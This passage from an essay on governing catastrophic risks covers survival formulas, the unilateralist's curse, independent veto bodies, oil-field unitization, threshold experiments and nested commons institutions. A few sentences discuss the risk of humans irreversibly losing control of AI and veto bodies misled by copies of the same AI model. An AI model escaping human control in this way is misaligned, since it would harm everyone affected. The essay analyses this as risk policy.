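Sandler (2023), in slides for the United Nations, also lists thresholds, where contributions must reach a certain level to take effect. The table shows what happens under each rule if four countries each contribute 10 units of effort and a fifth contributes 2.

| Rule | What counts | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
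| Sum | The total | 42 out of a possible 50 | Cutting emissions |
| Threshold | Whether the total reaches a set level, here 40 | Target met | Leaving enough fish to breed |
| Weakest link | The smallest contribution | 2 out of a possible 10 | Preventing a catastrophic release |
| Best shot | The largest contribution | 10 out of a possible 10 | Deflecting an asteroid |

Real cases can combine cumulative harm with thresholds. Emissions add up, but enough warming could also push an ice sheet past a threshold. Fishing reduces a stock gradually until too few fish remain for it to recover. A catastrophic release closely fits the weakest-link rule, because one actor can cause it even if forty-nine others show restraint.

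The rule also affects people's incentives. Under the weakest-link rule, a citizen of Anarchia who builds a lower dike than the neighbours floods their own land as well as everyone else's. Under best shot, everyone can wait for somebody else to do the work. Free-riding should therefore be least common under weakest link and most common under best shot. The experiments in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) confirmed this.

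This is only partly reassuring, because an actor that breaks a global restraint may expect to gain far more than the labour saved by building a low dike. But the weakest-link rule also gives careful actors a reason to help less careful ones. A rich country with secure laboratories may protect itself better by paying for locks on a poorer country's laboratories than by adding more to its own.

### The survival formula

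Suppose n actors could each commit an irreversible act, and each has a probability p of doing so in any year, independently of the others. The chance that none of them does so in T years is

(1 − p)^(nT)

If each of 50 actors has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a release in any year, the chance of getting through a century without one is about 0.7%. The chance of a release reaches 50% after about 14 years. A single actor with the same yearly probability would have about a 90% chance of lasting the century. For 50 actors to match that, each would need a yearly probability of about one in 50,000.

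*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) uses a two-parameter model to estimate how long a civilisation survives once biotechnology gives thousands or millions of people the power to end it. Even with optimistic assumptions about how people behave, the median is decades to centuries. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) works through an example using the roughly 180,000 people who wrote five or more scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. If each had a one-in-a-million chance per year of creating a plague that ended civilisation, civilisation's median lifespan would be 3.8 years. With 2,755 such people, it would be 251 years.

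Both inputs are guesses. Someone who has written five articles may not be able to make such a plague, and nobody has measured how many of the people who could make one would do so. If 180,000 people had posed that risk for ten years, the chance of no plague would have been about 17%. The absence of one suggests the example is too pessimistic, but only weakly, because nobody would be alive to observe the other outcome.

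Actors also differ in how likely they are to break restraint, and the most dangerous one can account for nearly all the risk. Suppose forty-nine actors each have a one in 100,000 chance of breaking restraint in a given year, and the fiftieth has a one in 100 chance. The group's restraint then has about a 35% chance of lasting a century. Without the fiftieth actor, the chance would be about 95%. Overseers who can identify that actor would reduce the risk far more by restraining it than by tightening the rules for everyone else.

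Uncertainty about p also matters. If p is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 100,000 for all fifty actors, the chance that restraint lasts a century is about 48%, because it would almost always last at the lower value. Using the average of the two values in the formula would give only 8%. The formula is therefore better for showing how risk grows with the number of actors than for predicting when restraint will break.

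### Why the yearly risk has to keep falling

A century is short compared with the periods that Ord and others have suggested for a long reflection. If a single actor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of breaking restraint each year, restraint has only a 37% chance of lasting 1,000 years, and about one chance in 22,000 of lasting 10,000. Even a central authority that had disarmed every rival would eventually fail if its own yearly risk stayed the same.

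*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which studies the risk that humans irreversibly lose control of AI, measures such danger as a hazard rate. This is the chance that a catastrophe happens in the current month, given that it has not happened yet. Adding up the monthly rates gives a cumulative hazard H, and the chance of survival is

e^(−H)

A hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which means an 11% chance of catastrophe. The fifty actors above have a combined hazard of about 0.05 a year, or 5 over a century. e^(−5) is the same 0.7% as before.

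Restraint can last indefinitely only if the total hazard over all future time is finite. Suppose the hazard is 0.1 in the first century and halves every century after that. The total never exceeds 0.2, so restraint has an 82% chance of never failing. If the hazard falls more slowly, to half its initial value in the second century, a third in the third, and so on, the total grows without limit and restraint eventually fails. It would still have about a 38% chance of lasting a million years, which may be good enough for a long reflection that is supposed to end.

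Stopping technological progress would not by itself reduce the hazard. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* distinguishes step hazard, the danger of training a stronger AI model with unknown properties, from state hazard, the danger of having a model with given abilities in the world. A pause in training removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues. Similarly, actors that could already build a replicator could still build one during a ban on new inventions.

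Better knowledge could reduce the danger that remains. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) presents a model in which safety research lowers every later hazard. To bring their hazard for the century down from 5 to about 0.1, the fifty actors would need to have it halved between five and six times from the start. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* acknowledges that nobody has measured how much research a halving takes. Other kinds of knowledge can increase the hazard, for example by making a dangerous organism cheap enough for many more people to build.

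The philosopher David Thorstad has made a related criticism of arguments for reducing existential risk. According to a summary of his *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, even a small improvement in humanity's chance of surviving for a very long time requires an enormous reduction in the risk per century. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, suggests that a benign superintelligent singleton might suppress the risks permanently. This would leave only one independent actor, and nobody outside it could stop it if it ceased to be benign.

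### The unilateralist's curse

An actor that causes a disaster may have meant well. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a wealthy Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits to provide "a touch of home" and some hunting. Many other people could have introduced wild rabbits but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this case to illustrate a general problem. Suppose several actors who care only about the common good can each take a step that affects everyone. Each estimates the value of the step, with some random error, and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. The step is then taken whenever the most optimistic actor's estimate is positive, even if all the other estimates are negative.

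Take a step whose true value is −1, so that nobody should take it, and let the errors follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. An actor goes ahead by mistake only if its error is greater than 1, which happens 16% of the time. With five actors, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.84^5 ≈ 58%

With twenty actors, the probability that at least one acts is 97%. No actor is biased towards acting, since each is as likely to underestimate the value as to overestimate it. But one overestimate is enough to cause the act, and the others cannot reverse it by holding back.

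One remedy is for the actors to share their evidence before deciding. If the five actors average their estimates, the chance of a mistake falls to about 1%. But they may not know who the others are, and when the dispute is over whether to publish a discovery, sharing the evidence can itself be dangerous.

Actors could also wait until their estimate is well above zero before taking a step. Careful bidders at an auction similarly offer less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is probably someone who overestimated it. If both the true values of possible steps and the errors in estimating them vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that the best cut-off is 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. A cut-off of 1 reduces the chance that at least one of four actors takes a step worth −1 from about 50% to 9%. The actors don't need to communicate,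 but they need a rough idea of how many others face the same choice.

The remaining remedy is for each actor to follow the group's decision, even while disagreeing with it. Actors can follow existing laws, hold a majority vote, or act on how they think such a vote would go. In the five-actor example, a majority would approve the harmful step only about 3% of the time. Even letting one arbitrarily chosen actor decide, such as the tallest, would reduce the risk from 58% to 16%. Obeying national laws does not help between countries, because the most optimistic country will permit the act.

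These remedies do not necessarily require a central authority. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed among themselves to pause research on recombinant DNA until a conference could discuss its safety. But the remedies do not work on an actor determined to go ahead. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of five nations voting on a geoengineering project when one intends to proceed whatever the result.

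Bostrom and colleagues also concede that many unilateral acts in history appear to have done good, such as Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Most colleagues with access would presumably have opposed the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against the principle of conformity. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the successes better, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action too strongly for other reasons. The historical record is also a poor guide to acts that nobody could survive or reverse.

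### Independent bodies as veto points

So far, each additional decision centre has added another chance of disaster. The effect reverses if an actor needs the consent of several centres before it can go ahead. Each centre is then a veto point. If k independent bodies each wrongly let an attempt through with probability q, an actor's yearly probability of committing the act falls from p to

p × q^k

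Suppose fifty actors each have a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of attempting a release. Together they would make about five attempts in a century. If one body can veto attempts but wrongly lets through one in ten, the chance of a century without a release is about 61%. With two such bodies acting independently it is 95%, and with three it is 99.5%. Fifty actors subject to three independent vetoes would be safer than one unchecked ruler with the same yearly chance of attempting a release, since the ruler has a 90% chance of going a century without one. A central authority could set up vetoes within itself, but they would help only if its leaders could not overrule them.

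The political scientist Martin Landau made the general case for such duplication in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). The paper opens with an emergency landing in which the pilot compensated for a faulty rudder by using other features of the plane. Landau argued that public organisations need spare capacity of this kind, and that reformers who treat all overlap as waste make government less reliable.

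The mathematician John von Neumann showed that a system can be more reliable than any of its parts. Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022) quotes Landau's point that adding parts one at a time multiplies reliability, and contrasts this with a process of 100 steps that each work 99% of the time. If every step has to work, the whole process succeeds only 37% of the time. Fifty actors without vetoes face the same problem, because all of them have to hold back every year. Acquisition Talk's *DoD’s attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021) also quotes Landau's argument that an organisation with the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors.

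Vetoes also block useful acts. If each of three bodies wrongly refuses a good proposal 20% of the time, only 51% of good proposals pass. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse, with the most pessimistic actor deciding for everyone, and cite vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. During a long reflection, a wrongful refusal would often only cause a delay, since the proposer could apply again. But a refusal could be disastrous if the proposal were an urgent defence, such as releasing one organism to stop another that was already spreading.

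### How the protection can fail

The calculation for three vetoes depends on the bodies failing independently. In 1982 a British Airways Boeing 747 lost all four engines over the Indian Ocean when it flew through volcanic ash, which clogged them. The plane could fly relatively safely on one engine, and engineers had considered losing all four practically impossible. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) describes this and other cases in which backups failed together. The Ariane 5 rocket had two identical guidance computers, and the same software fault shut both down within milliseconds. On another aircraft, the same maintenance staff had left the same seals out of all three engines.

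Suppose that in 5% of attempts a shared flaw, such as the same faulty laboratory test or copies of the same AI model, misleads all three veto bodies. The chance of a century without a release then falls from 99.5% to about 78%, and adding more bodies with the same flaw would hardly improve it. Adding bodies that use different methods would help more. Downer reports that in experiments, diverse designs are safer than identical ones, but less safe than they would be if they were fully independent.

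Vetoes also add little when their holders apply the same standard to the same evidence. *Learning and Communication Towards Unanimous Consent* (2024) models a project that needs everyone's approval. If the parties differ only in how strict they are, a proposer who convinces the strictest has convinced them all. In the model, the proposer also chooses which test to run, so veto bodies would be harder to mislead if they ran their own.

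Having more overseers can also make each one less careful. The political scientist Scott Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards at nuclear facilities could reduce security. Guards may leave the work to each other, managers who feel safer may take more risks, and one error may affect the whole system. Ghaffarzadegan simulated a security system with increasing numbers of guards in *How a System Backfires* (2008), and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn replied in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job* that these effects call for careful planning but do not show that extra guards bring no benefit.

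An overseer can also add to the danger. Downer imagines an aircraft that can fly on one engine, where each engine has a 10% chance of failing during a flight and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the plane. With two engines, the chance of losing the plane is about 2.8%. With four it is about 3.9%, because the added risk of an explosion outweighs the added protection against losing all power. Now suppose each of the three veto bodies kept a copy of the dangerous design in order to review it, and each had the same yearly chance of misusing or leaking it as any other actor. The chance of a century without a release would fall from 99.5% to about 74%. Overseers should therefore hold as little as possible of what they are guarding.

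Finally, a veto works only on actors that cannot go ahead without the approval of the body holding it. If five of the fifty ignored all three bodies, the chance of a safe century would be about 60%, roughly the same as with a single veto over all fifty. A body can enforce its veto if it controls something the actor needs. For example, if three suppliers in different countries each sold a necessary input, any one of them could stop a project by refusing to sell. But an actor that learned to make all three inputs itself would escape all three vetoes.

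## Resources that run out or tip over

A shared oil pool doesn't refill, so its users can only decide who gets how much and how fast. Fish stocks replenish themselves, but they may collapse, perhaps permanently, once fishing passes a threshold.

Neighbours limit their use of a shared resource partly because they will need each other's cooperation next year, and that reason weakens once the resource is nearly gone. Crossing a threshold can end their cooperation without warning. But if everyone can see the threshold coming, each user also has a selfish reason to stop short of it.

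### The race to pump a shared oil pool

American landowners usually hold the rights to the oil under their land and lease them to companies, so many firms often drill into the same pool. Under the rule of capture, the oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface. Oil flows underground towards the wells, so a firm that waits may lose the oil under its lease to a neighbour.

Racing to pump also reduces the total amount of oil recovered. In many fields, pressure from dissolved gas pushes the oil upwards. If too many wells release the gas early, the oil thickens and much of it stays in the rock permanently. Libecap and Wiggins (1985), in *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation*, report that pressure in one large Texas field fell by 46% in five years. They also cite trade-journal estimates from the 1940s that early joint management of such fields would recover two to five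 times as much oil as unrestrained pumping.

The remedy is unitization, in which one firm runs the whole field and all the firms share revenues and costs by a fixed formula. Despite the gains, unitization spread slowly. Libecap and Wiggins compared three states with different rules.

| State | When firms could form a unit | Consent needed | Share of oil from fieldwide units, 1948 | Share in 1975 |
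|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (mostly federal land) | From exploration onwards | Majority | 58% | 82% |
| Oklahoma | After developing the field | 63%, weighted by acreage | 9% | 38% |
| Texas | After developing the field | Everyone | 0% | 20% |

The zero for Texas in 1948 is weak evidence about its unanimity rule, because antitrust law effectively banned unitization there until 1949. The 1975 gap is better evidence. After adjusting for average field size and how depleted each state's fields were, Libecap and Wiggins estimated that federal policy raised Wyoming's unitized share 59 percentage points above Texas's, and that Oklahoma's rules raised its share by 14 points.

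They attribute most of the difference to timing. During exploration, nobody knows which leases are rich, so firms can agree to divide the proceeds by acreage. Once they have drilled, each knows more about its own part of the field than the others do. In one Texas field, firms' estimates of how porous the rock was differed by 60 to 100%, which helped delay agreement for nine years. The shares are also permanent, because once one operator has rearranged the wells, nobody can tell which lease the oil would have come from.

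Suppose a field will earn $100 million if the firms unitize now. Public data support a share of 8% for one firm, but its own engineers think its share should be 12%. If two more years of pumping would prove them right and cost the field $10 million, the firm would earn $10.8 million by waiting and $8 million by joining now. Its waiting would cost the other firms $12.8 million together. They could offer to pay the firm to join, but then every firm would have a reason to claim that its lease was better than it looked.

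The federal government also rewarded unitization with longer leases and an exemption from acreage limits, but these rewards alone don't seem to explain its success. They applied equally to older federal fields that firms had developed before trying to unitize, and there the talks dragged on or broke down much as they did in Texas. Wyoming's largest field, discovered in 1917, had no unit until 1939.

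The voting rule also mattered. In a random sample of 261 Oklahoma fields, 51% of the agreements had less than unanimous support, so a single dissenter could have blocked them under Texas's unanimity rule. Texas firms often settled for several smaller units instead. At the Slaughter field they formed 28, then drilled 427 wells along the boundaries to keep oil from crossing. Those wells cost more than $150 million and weren't needed for production.

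Firms can agree more easily when they are few and large. Libecap and Wiggins (1984), in *Contractual Responses to the Common Pool*, studied five oil pools where firms tried to limit output. *Contracting and the Commons*, a chapter comparing Libecap's work with Ostrom's, takes from that study the lesson that a few large firms can settle quickly. A firm with leases all over a field bears more of the damage from delay than a small firm with one rich lease, which bears little. Texas regulators also let small leaseholders drill more densely than their neighbours. The firms that resisted private agreements also opposed laws that would have forced them to join. Texas trade associations have drafted new legislation, but nobody introduced it, according to the IOGCC, an association of oil-producing states.

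Late agreement is common for other resources too. *Open-Access Losses and Delay in the Assignment of Property Rights* finds that people typically adopt formal property rights only after considerable waste. The oil fields suggest that states could divide distant star systems more easily before anyone knows which are valuable or who will reach them first. However, states dividing up space would have no equivalent of the landlord in Wyoming, which could set terms for the firms and earned more when they agreed.

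### Groundwater and the courts

By the 1930s, the southern California water users who took their disputes to court were in a similar race, pumping several underground basins faster than rain and rivers refilled them. Under California law, a pumper could gain a right to water through years of use, so anyone who cut back early risked a smaller share later. The political scientist William Blomquist studied eight of the region's basins in *Dividing the Waters* (1992), and Ostrom used several of them in *Governing the Commons*.

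Pasadena sued the other main users of the Raymond Basin in 1937. A state agency surveyed the basin for the court, giving all sides the same figures for how much water they were taking and how much they could safely take. All but one then agreed to cut their pumping by the same proportion. The judge imposed the same cut on the remaining company, which appealed and lost. West Basin, on the coast, had about 500 pumpers, and the process there took 16 years, from 1945 to 1961. Neighbouring Central Basin copied the method and finished in about three years. In each basin, an official called a watermaster then reported every party's pumping to the court and to the other users.

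The users worked out most of the terms, but the court supplied a shared set of facts, threatened to impose its own terms if talks failed, and bound those who refused to sign. Texas oil firms had none of this help. The physical problem was also easier. A basin refills, so its users were dividing a yearly flow, and they could buy imported water to replace what they gave up. Water was worth much the same whichever well it came from, so past pumping was a simple basis for shares. Even so, a court case did not guarantee a settlement. In the Mojave Desert, farther inland, small pumpers resisted, and the local water agency dropped its suit in 1976.

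### How a known threshold changes the choice

The court's survey showed pumpers roughly where the danger lay. In theory, knowing exactly where a threshold lies could be enough to make people cooperate without a court. Barrett (2013), in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, argued that if countries know how far they must cut emissions to avoid a catastrophe, and the cuts cost little by comparison, the threat of catastrophe deters any country from cutting less.

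*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) tested this idea with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student had €31 and could spend up to €11 on chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, an average of 15 per person, each member lost €15. Before buying, each student proposed a group total and announced how many chips they planned to buy, but neither was binding.

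The rules imply these earnings for one student:

| The student buys | No threshold, others buy 15 each | No threshold, others buy none | Threshold of 150, others buy 15 each | Threshold of 150, others buy none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 chips | €32.50 | €25.75 | €32.50 | €10.75 |
| No chips | €37.75 | €31.00 | €22.75 | €16.00 |

Without a threshold, the students face a prisoner's dilemma. Each earns more by buying nothing, whatever the others do, although all would earn more if everyone bought 15. The threshold turns this into a coordination game, in which the best choice depends on what the others do. A student who expects the others to buy 15 should do the same, since buying nothing would cost €9.75, but should buy nothing if they are expected to buy nothing. The group therefore still has to build confidence that everyone will contribute.

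Of the 20 groups of students who knew the threshold, 18 avoided the loss. Knowing how large the loss would be made no significant difference. In each of the two groups that failed, one student had bought far fewer chips than promised.

In the other 20 groups, the spin of a wheel set the threshold after the students had bought their chips, with every value from 100 to 200 equally likely. None of these groups avoided the loss. On average, they proposed a total of about 167 chips, more than the groups with a known threshold proposed, but bought only about 80. At least three-quarters of the students bought fewer than they had promised.

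The reason is that an uncertain threshold brings back the prisoner's dilemma. Once a group has bought 100 chips, each further chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. The buyer gains €0.15 from the lower risk plus the usual €0.05, but pays €1 for the chip. The whole group gains €2, so everyone wants somebody else to buy it.

A narrower range makes each chip more valuable, because it removes more of the risk. If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width W, full cooperation can sustain itself only if

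W ≤ X / (c − b)

where X is each person's loss in a catastrophe, c the price of an expensive chip and b what each chip pays its buyer. With the students' figures, W can be at most 15.8 chips.

*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested ranges on both sides of that limit. When the threshold was between 145 and 155, four of ten groups bought enough chips to be completely safe, and the other six had at least a 30% chance of escaping. When it was between 140 and 160, all ten groups failed. The students had little reason to notice the difference between the two ranges, yet it changed their behaviour much as the formula predicts.

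Communication also mattered. Milinski and colleagues (2008) ran an earlier version in which six players each had €40 and ten rounds to put €120 into a common fund, but could not talk. If they fell short, they had a 90% chance of losing whatever they had left. Only five of ten groups reached the target, and Barrett thinks the ban on communication was probably the main reason the others failed. At a 50% chance of loss, one group in ten succeeded, and at 10%, none did. The players in the 10% groups were being sensible, since paying a fair share left them with €20 and paying nothing left them with €36 on average.

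### Warnings that arrive halfway

Scientists hope to detect signs that a climate threshold is close, such as an ice sheet recovering more slowly from small disturbances. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, studied whether such a warning would lead people to act. They put 240 people in groups of six and again gave each person $40 and ten rounds. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, and the rest knew only that it lay between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups learned that it lay between $84 and $156, and some that it lay between $108 and $132.

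Those warnings left the middle of the range at $120. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested warnings that also raised the middle of the range, in a 2026 experiment with 750 people in groups of five, reported in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*. Groups first learned that the threshold was between 50 and 150 tokens. Halfway through, some learned that it was between 135 and 165, and others that it was between 145 and 155. The table shows the share of groups whose contributions reached the middle of the final range.

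| What groups knew | 2025 experiment ($120) | 2026 experiment (150 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact threshold from the start | 90% | 64% |
| Wide range throughout | 30% | 28% |
| Warning that narrowed the range by 70% | 40% | 28% |
| Warning that narrowed the range by 90% | 70% | 36% |

In the 2025 experiment, only the more precise warning raised contributions significantly. The rise in success from 30% to 70% was not statistically significant, because each condition had only ten groups. Even with the more precise warning, most groups aimed for the middle of the range and accepted a large risk. Another $2 from each player would have made them safe, but only two of the ten groups contributed enough for that.

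In 2026 the warned groups also contributed much more in the second half, but most were too far from 150 tokens to reach it. A group that had contributed 60 before the warning would need 90 more, and its five players could contribute at most 100 in the last five rounds. The warnings did help groups reach the original goal of 100 tokens. All 25 groups that received the precise warning reached it, compared with 80% of those that stayed with the first range, a difference of borderline statistical significance.

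The 64% in the top row also qualifies the earlier encouraging result about known thresholds. When groups knew the threshold was 100 tokens, all of them reached it. A player who paid a fair share kept 20 of 40 tokens at a threshold of 100, but only 10 at 150. A player who paid nothing in a group that failed kept 4. Players therefore had less to gain from trusting one another when the threshold was higher.

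### Fishing near a collapse

In all these games, people pay to prevent a loss. Fishers instead have to take less, and they can watch the stock as they fish. Lindahl, Crépin and Schill (2016), in *Potential Disasters can Turn the Tragedy into Success*, had small groups harvest a shared stock over many rounds while talking freely. For some groups, the stock grew much more slowly once it fell below a threshold. Those groups managed the stock more efficiently than the others. Lindahl and colleagues think the danger made people communicate better and commit more firmly to an agreement.

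Schill and other researchers later ran a similar game with 256 fishers in four communities on Colombia's Caribbean coast. Fishers who faced a possible collapse tended to take less, even when they did not know how likely it was. People who fish for a living may have habits of restraint that students lack. Frequent feedback may also help, since a group that can see its stock shrinking can take less before the stock collapses.

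### Thresholds outside the laboratory

Small groups can therefore handle some thresholds without an outside enforcer. Their chances are best when they know fairly precisely where the threshold is, can avoid it without giving up much, can talk, and can see what others are doing. A village fishing a lagoon may meet these conditions, but the users of the global climate do not, because scientists give wide ranges for its thresholds. It is also unknown how capable an AI system could become before its developers lost control of it. Tests on stronger systems might narrow the range, but building those systems could also cross the threshold.

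The players in these experiments risked a few tens of euros, dollars or pounds in a single session. A real catastrophe might be far worse relative to the cost of preventing it, which would change the theory's predictions in a way that larger stakes would not if both grew in proportion. If each student had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the formula would have allowed a range of 158 chips, and full cooperation could have sustained itself even if the threshold might have been anywhere between 100 and 200. Barrett and Dannenberg did not test losses that large, but the prospect of extinction might support restraint even when the threshold is very uncertain, provided that each actor believes in the danger and expects to share the loss.

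Repeated decisions also reduce the effect of uncertainty. In the 2025 experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, groups facing the widest range of uncertainty had a 42% chance on average of avoiding catastrophe over ten rounds, compared with almost no chance in Barrett and Dannenberg's single-round game. Governments have years to negotiate and can penalise countries that stay out. Barrett and Dannenberg point to the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer partly by restricting trade with countries that did not join.

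Other differences make the real problem harder. Players in each group had equal amounts of money, and the experimenters told them all the same odds. Real states are unequal and can dispute the odds, much as oil firms disputed the quality of their leases. Each state can favour the estimate that would require it to do the least.

A safety margin gives each member of a group a reason to contribute nothing. If all ten students in the game with a threshold of 150 had bought 17 chips, the group would have had 170 and could have survived one member buying none. The two extra chips would have cost each student a net €1. But once nine students have bought 17 each, the group has 153, so the tenth can buy none without causing a catastrophe and earns more by doing so. If several students reason this way, the group misses the threshold.

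When one actor could commit an act alone, everyone knows that the threshold is a single act. Restraint would still require unusually reliable people. In Barrett and Dannenberg's 20 groups with a known threshold, only two of the 200 students bought far fewer chips than they had promised, but each caused a whole group to fail.

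## Joining small institutions into a global system

The groups in these threshold experiments had at most ten members. Billions of people use the atmosphere, and many states and firms could become post-AGI actors, so a global system could not rely on everyone meeting in one room. Research on the commons usually recommends nesting small bodies within larger ones. *Design Principles for Local and Global Commons* argues that lessons from villages also apply to relations between states, because the problem has the same logical structure at both scales. It adds that a global regime is unlikely to last if it undermines the conditions for local cooperation.

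### Which level does which task

Ostrom's *Polycentricity, Complexity, and the Commons* describes how Maine's lobster fishery divides its rules among several levels. The lowest level consists of "harbour gangs", each made up of the fishers who work from one harbour. In the 1990s, when changes in the fishery were weakening the gangs, the state divided the coast into zones with elected councils. The councils soon set up an informal council of their own.

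| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Harbour gang | Admits members, defends its territory and sets daily fishing practices |
| Zone council | Limits traps and sets fishing days and times |
| Council of councils | Discusses problems that cross zone boundaries |
| State of Maine | Bans catching lobsters that are too small, too large or carrying eggs, and steps in when local control fails |

A zone can set trap limits because they mainly affect nearby fishers, while the state protects the breeding stock because it matters to the whole coast.

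The levels also rely on each other for enforcement. Gangs punish intruders by secretly destroying their gear. They also limit the number of fishers, so the state doesn't have to. In the late 1920s, when lobsters were scarce and many places had trouble enforcing the rules, the state threatened to close the fishery. By the late 1930s most fishers were complying and the stock had recovered. In the 1990s the state needed only about six patrol officers on the water for 6,800 lobster fishers, and those officers also policed every other fishery.

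Salmon are harder to protect locally because they migrate, and a group that spares fish may be leaving them for the next group to catch. In Washington State, a court decision in the mid-1970s gave Indian tribes with old treaties the right to half the fish passing through their usual fishing areas. The state and 21 tribes then began to manage the fishery together. Ostrom argues that the state's involvement makes it safe for each group to conserve, because the group knows that others are doing the same. The tribes contribute knowledge of particular stocks. The earlier system, run mainly by state and federal agencies, had lumped species together and paid little attention to the rivers that salmon need.

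Berkes (2002), in *Cross-Scale Institutional Linkages*, distinguishes vertical links between levels from horizontal links between bodies at the same level. Caribbean flying fish swim through the waters of at least six island nations, which have no government above them and can manage the stock only by agreement. A global system without a central authority would have only horizontal links at the top.

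### Local tyranny and leakage

Giving power to local bodies can produce very different results, even under the same law. *An Analytical Agenda for the Study of Decentralized Resource Regimes* (Andersson and Ostrom, 2007) compares two Bolivian municipalities. In San Rafael, illegal loggers had sometimes fought over timber with guns, and the central government was almost absent. After a 1996 reform gave municipalities more power over forests, the mayor created a 220,000-hectare reserve, included landowners' concerns in its management plans and set up a monitoring system. The leader of one illegal logging group later ran a lawful business.

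In Samaipata, about 200 miles away, decentralisation seems to have strengthened the ruling elite. The municipal government invested in the town and tourism but neglected the rural poor, who made up most of the population. Two places can't show how common either outcome is, but Andersson and Ostrom report mixed results across Bolivia and in other countries. They recommend back-up institutions at other levels, so that one level can make up for another's failures.

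A national government can restrain a local tyrant by protecting citizens' rights and overseeing how local officials use their powers. Residents can also move away, and Ostrom notes that local tyranny is worse where leaving is difficult. Both remedies are much weaker at the global level, where states have no government above them and residents have nowhere else to go.

Higher levels can also deal with leakage. Suppose a district stops clearing 100 hectares of forest a year. Some loggers move next door and clear 40 hectares there. The reduced supply raises the price of timber, which leads other people to clear another 20. The district has saved only 40 hectares, although its own records show 100. A body that covers all these places can count the total clearing and apply one limit.

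A body that cannot make rules for outsiders can sometimes change their incentives at the border. Since January 2026, the European Union has applied a carbon charge to imports such as steel and cement, partly to discourage producers from moving to countries with weaker climate rules. When harm accumulates, such a charge can make up for rules that cover only some countries. It would do little about a self-replicating technology, because a developer could move to the one country without rules and cause the same disaster from there.

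### How higher levels weaken lower ones

A larger body can also destroy the institutions it is supposed to support. Nepal nationalised its forests in 1957 to reduce deforestation. According to Berkes, this left local institutions powerless and created open access in practice. In Kerala, India, the government subsidised trawlers in the 1960s and 1970s to supply the international market for prawns, which set off a crisis in waters where small boats had fished.

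Berkes also compares Cree areas in two neighbouring Canadian provinces. Ontario had a well-organised wildlife agency by the end of the 1940s, while Quebec's agency had little presence in the north even in the 1970s. In the 1980s, the Cree in northern Quebec still managed wildlife effectively through their own institutions, but such institutions had almost disappeared in northern Ontario. Berkes infers that centralisation caused this decline, which is plausible, though the two areas may have differed in other ways.

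A central agency that takes over may also lose local information. Aboriginal hunters in northern Canada judge whether a caribou herd is growing or shrinking by watching how much fat the animals carry, a good indicator of their health. Government scientists relied mainly on population models. Officials could use both, but Berkes argues that government agencies often dismiss local knowledge when they take control.

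Formal recognition can strengthen a local body. In 1975, the James Bay and Northern Quebec Agreement recognised Cree hunting and trapping organisations and their authority over certain resources, mainly fish and wildlife. But writing local rules into law can make them hard to change.

Moving authority down from the international level has problems too. *The Challenge of Climate Change* describes how the law of the sea placed about a third of formerly international ocean under national control, because international authorities could not regulate fishing there. Governments could then exclude foreign boats but had little reason to restrain their own, and many subsidised larger fleets, which increased overfishing.

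### Six obstacles to scaling up

In their 1999 review, Ostrom and colleagues gave six reasons why global commons are harder to govern than local ones. Among them, larger groups find it harder to organise, agree on rules and enforce them. Cultural differences, and economic conflicts between richer and poorer countries, make shared interests harder to find. Global resources also affect each other in complicated ways. Climate policy, for example, can alter forests and the species that live in them. Faster economic and technological change also makes past lessons less useful.

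Another obstacle is that states are bound only by treaties they accept, so a global rule that covers everyone needs unanimous consent. A government can hold out for special privileges before it joins. Even if no state held out strategically, unanimity would be hard to reach among so many. If each of 190 states independently had a 99% chance of accepting a treaty, the chance that all of them would accept it would be only about 15%. A smaller group could go ahead alone, but its rules would not bind the states most likely to cause trouble. Among oil firms in Texas, one holdout could prevent agreement across a whole field, even though the firms had a state government above them.

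The last obstacle is that "we have only one globe with which to experiment". People who ruined a local resource could once move elsewhere, and their neighbours could learn from the mistake. There is no second Earth on which to test whether a global rule would have prevented a catastrophe.

Ostrom and colleagues still saw local successes as a starting point, and expected technology to help. Citizen-band radio, tracking devices and the internet already let large groups monitor one another. A global system would need both these tools and much more trust between strangers than any earlier commons institution had needed.

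### Stern's revised principles

In *Design principles for global commons*, Stern (2011) asked which of the eight design principles still apply at a global scale. He began by comparing typical local and global commons.

| Feature | Local commons | Global commons |
|---|---|---|
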